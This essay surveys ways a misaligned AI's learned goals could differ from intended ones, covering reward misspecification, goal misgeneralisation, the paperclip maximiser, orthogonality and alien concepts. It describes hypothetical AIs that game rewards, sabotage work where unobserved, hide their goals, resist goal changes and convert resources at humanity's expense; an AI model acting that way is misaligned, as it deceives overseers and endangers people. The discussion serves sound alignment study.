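# The Ways a Misaligned AI's Goals Can Be Alien

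## What a goal is made of, and four ways it can differ from the intended one

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their builders want. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, though authors disagree about how to define misalignment. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contrasts definitions based on an agent's goals with those based on its behaviour. Much of the writing on advanced AI is about goals, and writers often call a misaligned AI's goals "alien".

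Calling a misaligned AI's goals alien can mean at least four different things. The AI might want something that no human has ever wanted. It might use categories that humans lack and want things defined in those terms. It might care about ordinary things in grotesque proportions, or want one thing at work and the opposite elsewhere. An argument for one of these possibilities may not support the other three. Telling them apart requires some account of what a goal consists of, and before that, of how a machine can end up with a goal that nobody gave it.

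### How an AI acquires a goal nobody chose

Developers mostly train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. In reinforcement learning, a system (called an agent) tries out behaviour, a program or a human rater scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Chatbots first go through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict mostly human-written text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the pretrained model.

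The intended goal, the reward and the learned goal are easy to confuse. The *intended goal* is what the people who train the AI want it to pursue. The *reward* is the score they actually compute. The *learned goal* is what the trained AI pursues, so far as it pursues anything. If a company trains an assistant to help its users, the intended goal is that users end up better off, and the reward might be how often they press a thumbs-up button. The learned goal is whatever now steers the assistant's replies, which nobody at the company wrote down or can simply look up.

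The reward can fail to match the intended goal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r*(x, y) for what developers want from an output y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the score used in training. It counts the reward as misspecified whenever r̃ ranks outputs in a different order from r*. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example in which an AI drove a car that had to merge onto a simulated highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average velocity. Small models merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average velocity, because the far more numerous cars on the main road never had to brake, but it also raised the average commute time, because the stopped car never finished its trip.

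Even when the reward is flawless, the learned goal can differ from it. In the best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The experimenters then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. The end of the level was a *proxy*, something that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent came to pursue instead.

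Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that the agent in such cases pursues the wrong goal competently. An agent that fell into a pit would have lacked skill, and more skill would have fixed the problem. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the distinction matters in practice because if an agent plans with a model of the world and a biased internal measure of what is good, improving its model of the world can make things worse, as it gets better at planning towards the wrong thing.

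Even a correct reward does not determine which goal an AI learns. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, gave an example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching its target, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then favors reaching the target and reaching red things equally. Only a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior could separate them, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such situations "distinguishing". The dangerous case is when training includes almost none of these situations and deployment consists mostly of them.

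Varied training helps reduce misgeneralisation. In the CoinRun work, the agent became less likely to run past the coin as its training levels grew more diverse. Thorstad argues more broadly that the range of possible misgeneralisations narrows as systems grow more capable and encounter more environments, and that the published examples rely heavily on very simple agents. He gave GPT-4o, a language model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence about what it pursues, since a system can describe a goal accurately without having it.

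Language models also give some direct reason for caution. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took snapshots of a model from different points in its pretraining and trained each further on the same examples of insecure code. Some snapshots became measurably more misaligned on unrelated questions, and others became slightly safer. So the training data alone did not determine what the models learned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the general worry that training rewards an AI for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown.

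Turner's essay argues against assuming that a system trained on reward wants reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. An agent that has just put trash in a bin was presumably processing information about trash and bins, so those computations get stronger. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some of this dispute is about scope, since the essay now carries a note restricting it to one family of training methods. In a later follow-up, Turner also concedes that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, which gives training something reward-related to strengthen. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect training to produce it spontaneously.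 He also notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its code to pass a test may want the score, or may have picked up a habit of making tests pass. Each case therefore needs evidence that reward is the learned goal.

### A simple schema

For comparing goals it helps to have a common form to write them in. A serviceable one is

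V(s, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(c) · vᵢ(fᵢ(s))

where s is a situation, some way things could turn out, and c is the context in which the AI is acting. Each fᵢ is a concept: it takes a situation and returns how much of something there is in it, such as the user's health. Each vᵢ turns that amount into value, and its shape records whether more is always better or whether there comes a point of enough. The weight wᵢ fixes how much that item counts against the others in context c.

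Suppose a man writes to the assistant about pains in his chest, hoping to hear that they are nothing. The assistant can send him to a doctor or reassure him. Score his health and his approval from 0 to 1 and let the vᵢ leave the scores as they are. Sending him to a doctor yields, say, 0.9 for health and 0.2 for approval; reassurance yields 0.3 and 0.9. An assistant with the intended goal might put a weight of 10 on health and 1 on approval. The doctor then comes to 9.2 and the reassurance to 3.9, so the man gets the unwelcome advice. (The numbers are invented, and a weight means nothing until one has fixed the units of whatever it multiplies.)

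An *end* is anything given a non-zero weight for its own sake. The assistant may ask the man's age, but knowing it has no term of its own in the sum and matters only because it makes better advice possible. A means can become an end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. People tend to credit a situation for what it leads to as well as for what it is, so a reward learned from their judgements mixes the two kinds of value. In the paper's worked example, even a slight mixture was enough for severe misalignment.

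None of this implies that any AI contains such a formula. The schema summarises what a system's choices favour, much as an economist's utility function summarises a shopper's, and the system's internal workings may look nothing like it. How well it fits a given system is an empirical question. For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 toy agents to find objects of a certain colour and shape in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, where training had not settled which to prefer, and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fit. After enlarging the set to 298 agents, they modelled each object's value as a weighted sum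 over its colour and shape. This model predicted preferences from training history, using ten hidden variables for networks of 4.8 million parameters, and did better than a version with interactions between features. The agents often kept valuing a feature learned in the first stage of training after a second stage in which it was no longer useful, and the model reproduced this.

Brown and Young used one network design in one sort of maze, and their objects, each made of a colour and a shape, suit a weighted sum about as well as any objects could. They say that more complex goals may not break up this way. For a language model, the schema is better used as a vocabulary for describing differences between goals than as a fitted model.

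### The four differences

The learned goal can differ from the intended one in any part of the schema. These differences can occur together, and one can cause another, but each has its own test.

An AI has *foreign ends* when it wants something for its own sake that no human wants that way. In the schema, a term that would have weight zero for every human has a non-zero weight. The test is whether anyone would still want the thing if it led to nothing else. For example, replies that close on a sentence of exactly eleven words might score slightly better in training, and the assistant might come to want eleven-word closings. Everyone understands what such a closing is, but nobody wants one for its own sake. To find out whether the assistant does, one can remove the reward for the pattern and make the assistant choose between a helpful reply without it and a useless reply with it. Turner's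 essay defines a reward-seeker by the same kind of choice, between reward without the finished task and the finished task without reward. If the assistant drops its closings as soon as they stop bringing approval, it wanted them only as a means.

*Foreign concepts* are categories that humans do not have but that the AI uses to frame its goal. Some fᵢ then responds to a feature of the world for which people have neither a word nor a workable description. One test is whether a person with plenty of examples, and time to study them, could learn to sort new cases as the AI does. In this case, the assistant pursues something that coincided with help in every conversation it trained on. In other conversations, it treats some replies as help and others as worthless, and researchers who have collected thousands of its judgments cannot say what the replies it treats as help have in common.

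A wrong concept can still be one that people understand. The highway car's reward used average velocity where the designers cared about commuting time. Pan and colleagues class this as an "ontological" misspecification, but any traffic engineer understands both quantities. Their classification also concerns the rewards that designers write, not the goals that systems learn from them. Similarly, any child understands "the end of the level" in CoinRun.

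An AI with *strange weights* values things that people value, but in proportions that no human would accept. The test is whether any human who faced the same trade-off and knew the same facts would choose as the AI does. The problem may be in the weights wᵢ or in the curves vᵢ, as when value keeps rising with every extra bit of approval long after a person would have had enough. If we swap the two weights in the chest-pain case, so that approval counts 10 and health counts 1, reassuring the man scores 9.3 and recommending a doctor scores 2.9, so the assistant tells him he is fine.

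This difference is a matter of degree, whereas having foreign ends is not. Many people flatter, but very few would let a stranger die for a compliment, so a test has to offer trades extreme enough to show which kind of flatterer the assistant is. Thorstad's mild example is a system that slightly overvalues situations in which humans drink green tea. It is misaligned by a strict definition, but hardly anyone would call it alien. He calls the other extreme "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent treats some ways of disempowering humanity as far less bad than they are.

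An AI has *context-bound drives* when what it pursues changes with the situation or adds up to no single goal. The weights wᵢ(c) change with the context c, possibly so much that no single list of weights describes the system. The test is whether the AI's preference between the same two outcomes reverses when the setting changes but the stakes don't. In this version, the assistant gives a user excellent advice in a chat window but plants faults in that user's software project once connected to it.

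Before concluding that an AI's goal changes with its setting, a tester has to rule out two other explanations. The first is that the goal stays the same but different settings call for different replies. A good assistant is terse in an emergency and patient with a student, and wants the same thing in both cases. The facts that change which reply would help belong to s, not to the weights. The second is that the AI has one stable, hostile goal, and might help wherever it expects someone to check and sabotage wherever it does not. Its behaviour would then change with the setting while its weights stayed the same, so the tester has to vary what the AI believes about being watched as well as where it is working.

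### Alien machinery and alien beginnings

People also call an AI alien because of how it works inside or how it came about, but neither is a claim about its goal. Reviewing the claim that current methods produce a tangle of strange drives, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that it isn't enough for an AI's behaviour to emerge from a mess of heuristics and circuits, since human behaviour does too, or for its circuits to work differently from ours. In his view, what matters is how far the behaviour of the whole system diverges from a human-like alternative. An assistant built unlike any brain could weigh health against approval exactly as a good nurse does, and it would then pass all four tests.

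Unfamiliar machinery is still some evidence about how a system will behave, because tests cover only a finite number of cases. A system that reaches human-like answers in an inhuman way may answer differently from humans in a case nobody tested. Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers. Specially altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool a classifier, but classifiers are often reliable enough for practical use.

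Natural selection shaped humans and gradient-based training shapes AIs, and writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the comparison. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it, which suggests that AI training may also fail to produce the intended goals. Carlsmith argues that the cases differ crucially because evolution could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, a concept no human had until recently. A language model, by contrast, probably has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in its development, before anyone tries to train it to pursue them. This makes human-like goals more likely but does not guarantee them, because an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it.

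## Ends that no human holds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think an AI could know exactly what honesty is yet care only about things that no person has ever cared about. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, where the core of the argument is on a page called *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. In their account, this could happen even if the AI's makers asked for nothing foolish or evil and the AI didn't resent their requests. The AI would steer towards something that looks pointless to us, and human extinction would be a side effect.

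### From the squirrel to the machine

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with squirrels. Food runs short in winter, and squirrels with even a slight instinct to hide nuts were more likely to live until spring and mate. Over many generations, natural selection turned this instinct into a compulsion. In principle, it could have produced a squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan. But that squirrel would have to understand how winter, eating and mating connect, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain that could do this. So squirrels hoard because they want to hoard, and plausibly don't know that hoarding is why they have food later. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were.

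The human taste for sugar has a similar history. Natural selection could much more easily produce genes that tied pleasure to sweetness than genes that gave people a concept of nutrition and made them want it. The sweet food our ancestors ate was usually nourishing, so the shortcut worked. Then, though their tastes hardly changed, people learned to make food that excites the taste buds more than anything in the wild does. A person who ate only the tastiest of it would now find it harder to attract a mate and have children.

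Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for AI, works in much the same way. It strengthens whichever mechanism improves the score soonest, which may be a shallow drive that happens to match what the trainers want. The AI then pursues the object of that drive for its own sake, as the squirrel does. The drive looks like the intended goal until the AI becomes more capable, or encounters something new, and finds ways to satisfy the drive without achieving that goal.

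Part of this depends on timing. Squirrels evolved an instinct because their brains at the time couldn't support a better-aimed motive, whereas a language model has usually read a great deal of human writing about helping people before anyone trains it to help. But Yudkowsky and Soares have another argument that applies even to an AI with no instincts. Suppose training could only produce planners with long-term goals. It would still not settle whether they aim at being helpful or at being told they were, just as training in Turner's example couldn't distinguish between pursuing the target and pursuing red things.

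This second argument is harder to rebut, but it gives less reason to expect goals that no human holds. A shallow drive could attach to anything that happened to accompany a high score, even the length of a closing sentence. Ambiguity between two descriptions of good behaviour tends to produce goals close to the intended one, such as wanting to hear that one has been helpful, which is a very human wish.

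In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kindness was something of an accident. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model and imagining themselves in the other person's place. This process also affected their own feelings, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start out with a brain like ours, so it has to learn what people are like from the outside, and it can do that without feeling what they feel.

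Even if this is right about prehistory, it explains why an AI might lack a human end, not why it might have a foreign one. An AI with no sympathy whose only end was to be admired would be dangerous, but we would recognise the type. In the schema, its weight on other people's suffering is zero, but it has no new term. The argument still matters for foreign ends, because sympathy is one of the things that might have restrained them.

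### Paperclips, stones and tiny shapes

The best-known example of an alien goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence with this "completely arbitrary" goal, which would resist any attempt to change it. In his version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

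LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these ideas took shape, has a short entry on alien values that imagines creatures who spend all their time building heaps that each contain a prime number of rocks. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a dialogue between two birds whose species evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it has a prime number of stones, so thirteen is correct and nine is not. The supplement's page *Orthogonality* continues the conversation. The boy-bird worries that if other species don't feel this, correctness must be arbitrary. The girl-bird compares correctness with humour. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes the birds will find funny without finding any of them delightful. It wouldn't be disagreeing with the birds about jokes, because it wouldn't be asking the same question.

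A human reader is in the same position with respect to the nests, able to check that thirteen is prime and nine isn't, but indifferent to how many stones a nest has. We share the birds' concept, and only their end is foreign to us. The same goes for the paperclip maximiser. People know what paperclips are and want them to hold paper together or to sell at a profit, but no human gives paperclips any weight apart from their uses. In the schema, fᵢ counts paperclips and is the same for humans and the machine, while the weight wᵢ is zero for every human and large for the machine. An argument that an AI might want paperclips is therefore not evidence that it would think in categories we lack.

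According to a historical note in the Alignment Forum's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many people took the paperclip example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips. The note reports that Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal and whose internal processes converged on one that looks arbitrary to us. On this account, the "paperclips" were tiny molecular shapes, hence "squiggles".

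The earliest paperclip message that anyone seems to have found is Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. It mentions an intelligence devoted to "manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", but doesn't mention molecules or explain how the machine got its goal. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that he had been thinking of a utility function that looks random to us and happens to get the most value per gram from tiny structures resembling a paperclip. He believes he described this in an older message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to whoever found it. Nobody appears to have claimed the money, and the surviving messages don't settle whether this was the original idea. His memory may well be right, but the version that reached the public was about ordinary paperclips.

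The two versions differ in what goes wrong and in what the AI wants. Bostrom's programmers design the wrong goal, whereas in the squiggle version training goes astray even when the people in charge are aiming at something sensible. Bostrom's machine wants paperclips. The squiggle maximiser wants whatever its utility function scores highly, and squiggles are only the most efficient way to get it. That could be something we have a name for, or something no human has ever had a concept of. Someone who watched it fill a galaxy with squiggles would still have to work out what it was after. So the squiggle version may involve foreign concepts as well as a foreign end, but the example leaves this open.

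### Possible, likely, without limit

Discussions of the paperclip maximiser often conflate three claims that need separate arguments: that an AI could have an end that no human holds, that training is likely to produce such an AI, and that it would pursue its end without limit.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), implies that an AI could have ends no human holds. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a "final goal" is what this report calls an end. The usual argument for the thesis involves a bribe. In the Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Yudkowsky edited with others, aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We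 could easily work out how to make a great many, and we wouldn't forget to eat in the meantime. Another mind could do the same reasoning without payment, because it wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person wouldn't give up after realising that cubes are boring, and neither would a mind that simply wanted cubes.

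The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong version. The weak version holds that at least one possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong version adds that this agent needs no peculiar defect to keep wanting them, so it can be as good at making paperclips as we would be if someone paid us. The strong version matters more for safety, because a paperclip maximiser that had to be not intelligent enough to notice how pointless paperclips are wouldn't be much of a threat. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines.

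The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover those facts as it discovers mathematical ones, and would then act on them. Bostrom replies that his thesis is about planning ability, not everything philosophers mean by reason. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Similarly, even if moral facts would move any fully rational agent, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals. This seems enough to show that a capable AI could be unmoved by moral facts, though it leaves open how often the ability to plan and the ability to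 grasp moral facts occur separately in systems that people actually build.

None of this makes foreign ends likely. Bostrom notes that even if an AI could in principle have a particular goal, giving it that goal may not be easy in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares also say the thesis doesn't cover which preferences are easy to instil. The Alignment Forum entry argues that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, a claim that *some* mind has a given property has 2 to the power of a million chances to be true. But that argument is about which minds exist in a very large space of possible minds, and training doesn't pick from that space at random.

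So the case that foreign ends are likely has to rest on the squirrel argument and others like it. People who take the danger seriously disagree about what sort of foreign end to expect. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only preferences that gradient descent makes disproportionately easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended. Much of the disagreement is probably about method. In Bostrom's 2003 story programmers design the goal, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe a process that nobody steers in detail. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the literal paperclip maximiser is one of the less likely foreign ends, because its goal is so simple.

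There is little evidence from machines, and it comes from small agents in toy worlds. The agent trained to open chests came to value keys more than chests, and Brown and Young's agents kept valuing a feature after it had stopped being useful. These results show that training can leave an AI with an end that no longer serves its original purpose. It seems plausible that a large system would pick up some odd drive of this kind, but much less clear that the drive would outweigh everything else the system had learned to care about.

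The paperclip story is frightening mostly because of the third claim, that the AI would pursue its end *without limit*. In the schema this depends on the curve vᵢ, and orthogonality doesn't constrain its shape. One of Bostrom's own examples is an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a task that can be finished. The biological cases also fit the claim badly, since people with a sweet tooth eventually stop eating cake and squirrels do other things besides hoard. Evolution, which is used as evidence that foreign ends are likely, mostly produced ends that can be satisfied and that compete with other ends.

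Even a limited end, however, may call for unlimited means. The Alignment Forum's entry on squiggles describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts all available matter into computers to do it. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping others from altering their goals. And if an AI has many ends, a single unlimited one is enough to make it use up whatever resources the others leave.

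The boy-bird raises a different hope. Advanced aliens would be so rich, he says, that they could put the correct number of stones in their nests using almost none of their resources. The girl-bird replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens. For people, the same hope depends on whether an AI with a foreign end gives human welfare a small weight or none, and either is possible. If the weight is small, a rich enough AI might leave us something, unless value fragility is true and slightly wrong values are enough to ruin the world once an AI optimises them strongly. If the AI gives human welfare no weight, we would be safe only if the foreign end had some limit or something outside the AI stopped it.

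### Wanting a saucer of mud

"Wanting" may not be the right word for any of this. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a similar doubt about a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything. She thought we should first look for something he finds desirable about having the mud and, if there is nothing, conclude that he is talking nonsense. She allowed that the man might be wrong about the mud, but wrote, in a passage discussed in *On Desiring the Desirable*, that the good he sees in it "must really be one of the many forms of good".

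If Anscombe is right, it may be impossible to want paperclips for their own sake, and the idea of foreign ends would be confused. Vida Yao's *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (2019) discusses several replies to her. Michael Smith describes a man who has always had a yen to drink paint, and holds that knowing this partially justifies his drinking it. Kieran Setiya imagines someone trying to get a drink from a vending machine by putting a coin into a nearby pencil sharpener, and suggests that learning he had been conditioned to do this by another person makes his behaviour intelligible as an action. James Lenman thinks the trouble with Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud is partly grammatical, and that a weird desire becomes intelligible once the person says exactly what he wants to be the case.

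Yao doesn't think any of these help. On her view, to find a desire intelligible is to be able to respond to the person as a fellow agent, for example with resentment or admiration. Learning that a man has always wanted to drink paint doesn't let us respond to him that way. We end up managing him, treating him or keeping our distance. She also rejects the doctrine that people often draw from Anscombe, that we desire only what seems good to us. (It is controversial whether Anscombe held it.) Yao instead sets the limit at what human beings can find attractive, whether or not it seems good to them. She calls whatever lies outside that limit the *adesirable*.

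None of this stops a machine from making paperclips. Yao asks what counts as a human desire, and an end in the schema needn't be one. Those who reserve the word "want" for people and animals can use another word for what the machine does, but it would build the same factories. We can follow its planning quite easily, as the story of the bribe shows, but we can't see what is appealing about its end.

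According to *The Guise of the Good*, a survey of the doctrine Yao rejects, we can relate to someone whose behaviour seems very strange by supposing that they see at least something good in it. That assumption will mislead us when the end is foreign. A researcher would have to infer the AI's end from its choices alone, and would be tempted throughout to attribute a human motive to it.

Yao's limit also fixes a weakness in defining foreign ends as things that no human wants for their own sake. Among billions of people, someone may have an urge to do almost anything, and under that definition a single person with an urge to drink paint could make drinking paint a human end. A person who has to wash her hands seven times before leaving the house feels a strong urge to do it but may find nothing attractive in it. Under Yao's limit, her urge therefore doesn't make a seventh washing a human end,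 and an AI that pursued seventh washings for their own sake would have a foreign end.

Cruel ends can still be intelligible to humans. Yao follows Anscombe in finding the desires of a genocidal Nazi officer intelligible. Genocide is not even plausibly good, but a human being could plausibly think it was. An AI that wanted to dominate everyone would be monstrous in a way familiar from history, and its end would not be foreign in the sense used here.

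### When a proxy counts as a foreign end

An obvious objection to the argument is that people usually like proxies for good things too. If an AI learned to want smiles or thanks when its trainers wanted happy users, it would want things that many people want. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying this about humans. They think love and friendship are also proxies, by-products of a process that selected for something else, and are no less precious for that.

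An end that started out as a proxy isn't foreign if people could want it too. The test is to remove everything that makes people want the proxy and see whether the AI still wants what remains. By this test, sweetness is a human end. Many people enjoy diet drinks that contain no sugar, although sugar is the reason people have a taste for sweetness. If an AI came to want sweet tastes, its trainers might be baffled, but the end would be ordinary.

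Smiles are a harder case because people do value them. The Alignment Forum entry on squiggles describes an AI that aims to increase the number of smiles in the world and does so by reconfiguring people's faces or filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Parents want their babies to smile, perhaps partly for its own sake, but they want the smile to come from a pleased baby and would not want it fixed in place by surgery. An AI that pursues smiles whether or not anyone is pleased has an end that no human holds, even though that end came from something people like.

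Whether an AI's end is one that humans hold can depend on how the end is described. A chatbot that wants its users to press a thumbs-up button might want people's approval, which is a human end, or it might only want the button to send a signal. Both descriptions fit all of its ordinary conversations. A tester could distinguish them by letting the chatbot choose between a user's sincere thanks without a rating and a rating from an automatic script. The chatbot's end is human if it prefers the thanks, even if it overvalues approval, and alien if it prefers the script's rating. Hardly anyone would be content with that rating if no person would ever see it, and people who buy fake followers mostly do so to impress real ones.

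By this test, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level doesn't have an alien goal. Plenty of people who play platform games like reaching the end of a level, and would like it just as much without a coin there.

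## Concepts that humans do not have

Anyone can state a paperclip maximiser's goal, because everyone knows what a paperclip is. Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim, that an AI wouldn't share the categories in which people state goals. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He argued that nobody knew what the language model GPT-3 was thinking, both because the numbers inside it were unreadable and because whatever they encoded was very likely too strange to translate into human thoughts.

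The concepts an AI thinks in limit the goals it can have, because every goal has to use some set of categories. Del Rivo points out in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* that an AI can aim at paperclips only if its model of the world contains paperclips. In the schema, each fᵢ has to draw on the AI's *ontology*, the set of categories in which it represents the world. If nothing in that ontology came close to "health", no choice of weights could make the AI care about health.

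Alignment researcher John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to item 33. Wentworth expects AIs to share most human concepts, but he works out what would follow if they didn't. In his deliberately oversimplified version, human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Nobody could then give the AI human values, or get it to follow instructions as intended, because the words of the instructions would have no reliable counterpart inside it. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own category of "humans", and would replace us with something else in that category that took fewer resources. Researchers who tried to read its internal states would find rough correlations that broke down in new situations. A clever enough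 AI could work all this out, so it would expect its goals to differ from ours and would have reason to hide them. In such a world, Wentworth thinks, a 99% probability of doom is reasonable. He puts perhaps 10 to 20% on Yudkowsky being basically right.

Wentworth adds that the more realistic worry is that human concepts can be translated into the AI's terms but the translation is long, so developers would need very precise training to instil them. The dispute is then about how long a description of "human" or "helpful" would have to be in the AI's own terms, which might differ a good deal from one concept to the next.

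### Which concepts are likely to differ

Yudkowsky's comment under Wentworth's post is much milder than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about action, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease isn't a feature of the environment, and an AI that has nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of several methods solves them, with no category that matches ours. He thinks human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, are both heavily reflective.

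Other commenters doubted that this puts human values out of reach. One pointed out that we could describe what an animal species values without sharing any of it. Another argued that an AI that has to predict people will represent their values because doing so improves its predictions, much as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone guess which mistakes students will make. This seems right. An AI may never find anything easy, but a chatbot still has good reason to track what people find easy to understand. But an AI can track this without caring about it, and the commenter didn't expect the AI to adopt the values it represents.

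Del Rivo offers more general reasons to expect alien concepts. There may be many ways to divide up the world, with ours reflecting our needs and the structure of our brains. There may be more useful concepts than ours, which an AI would invent to do its work well. And the truth about the world may be very strange, in which case an AI would leave our categories behind as its model improved. Computing demands are a reason to expect familiar concepts instead, since nobody needs quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. But an advanced concept can also reduce the computation a hard problem requires, and he expects computing demands to matter less as AI advances.

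He then considers different kinds of concepts separately. *Perceptual* concepts, such as dog, table or this particular person, probably won't become alien, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs reliably than by the features people use, however clever the AI becomes. *Theoretical* concepts very likely will become alien, as our fundamental physics has changed completely since the ancient Greeks, while our idea of a dog has hardly changed. *Specialised* concepts are ones that people invent for some activity, like the pawn in chess. Nobody would see a piece of wood as a pawn unless they already knew the game, and Del Rivo thinks an AI would probably invent many such concepts for activities we have never thought about.

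Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts in physics to overlap with ours, while Del Rivo expects them to be strange. These views are compatible because Yudkowsky is asking whether an AI will lack human concepts, and Del Rivo is asking whether it will have additional ones. An AI could have both kinds, just as a physicist who thinks in quantum fields still knows what a chair is. Extra concepts make an AI's reasoning hard to follow, and Del Rivo worries that a system could hide its intentions behind them, but they make its *goal* foreign only if the goal is defined in terms of them.

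The main argument that human and AI concepts will overlap is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. In his 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth gives the example of a gas. Its chaotic motion soon wipes out all information about it except a few quantities, such as energy, particle count and volume, so those are the right quantities for any mind to use. According to *What Values May an AI Learn?*, a January 2026 post that weighs this hypothesis against alienness, "tree" is probably natural in the same way. Love and laughter may be harder for a mind without the brain circuitry for them, and "kindness" and "helpfulness" may be less natural than they seem to us. The concepts in doubt are therefore roughly the ones Yudkowsky doubted, those that matter most for alignment.

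### Concepts a person could learn

If an AI has a concept that humans don't have, people might be able to learn it, be unable to learn it, or mistake it for a concept they already have. These cases call for different responses, and the evidence for each differs a lot.

Most of the evidence about learnable concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, became better than any human player by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could still read many human chess concepts from its network's activity. This is evidence against the more sweeping versions of item 33, though chess is a favourable case because the rules are the same for everyone.

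Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts that only the machine had. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a simple direction that separated them. This gave far too many candidates, so they applied two filters:

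- A concept had to be teachable. An earlier version of the network, which rarely found the right move in positions that exemplified the concept, had to get better at new positions after training on some examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- It had to be new. Patterns in AlphaZero's own games had to account for the direction better than patterns in human games did. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

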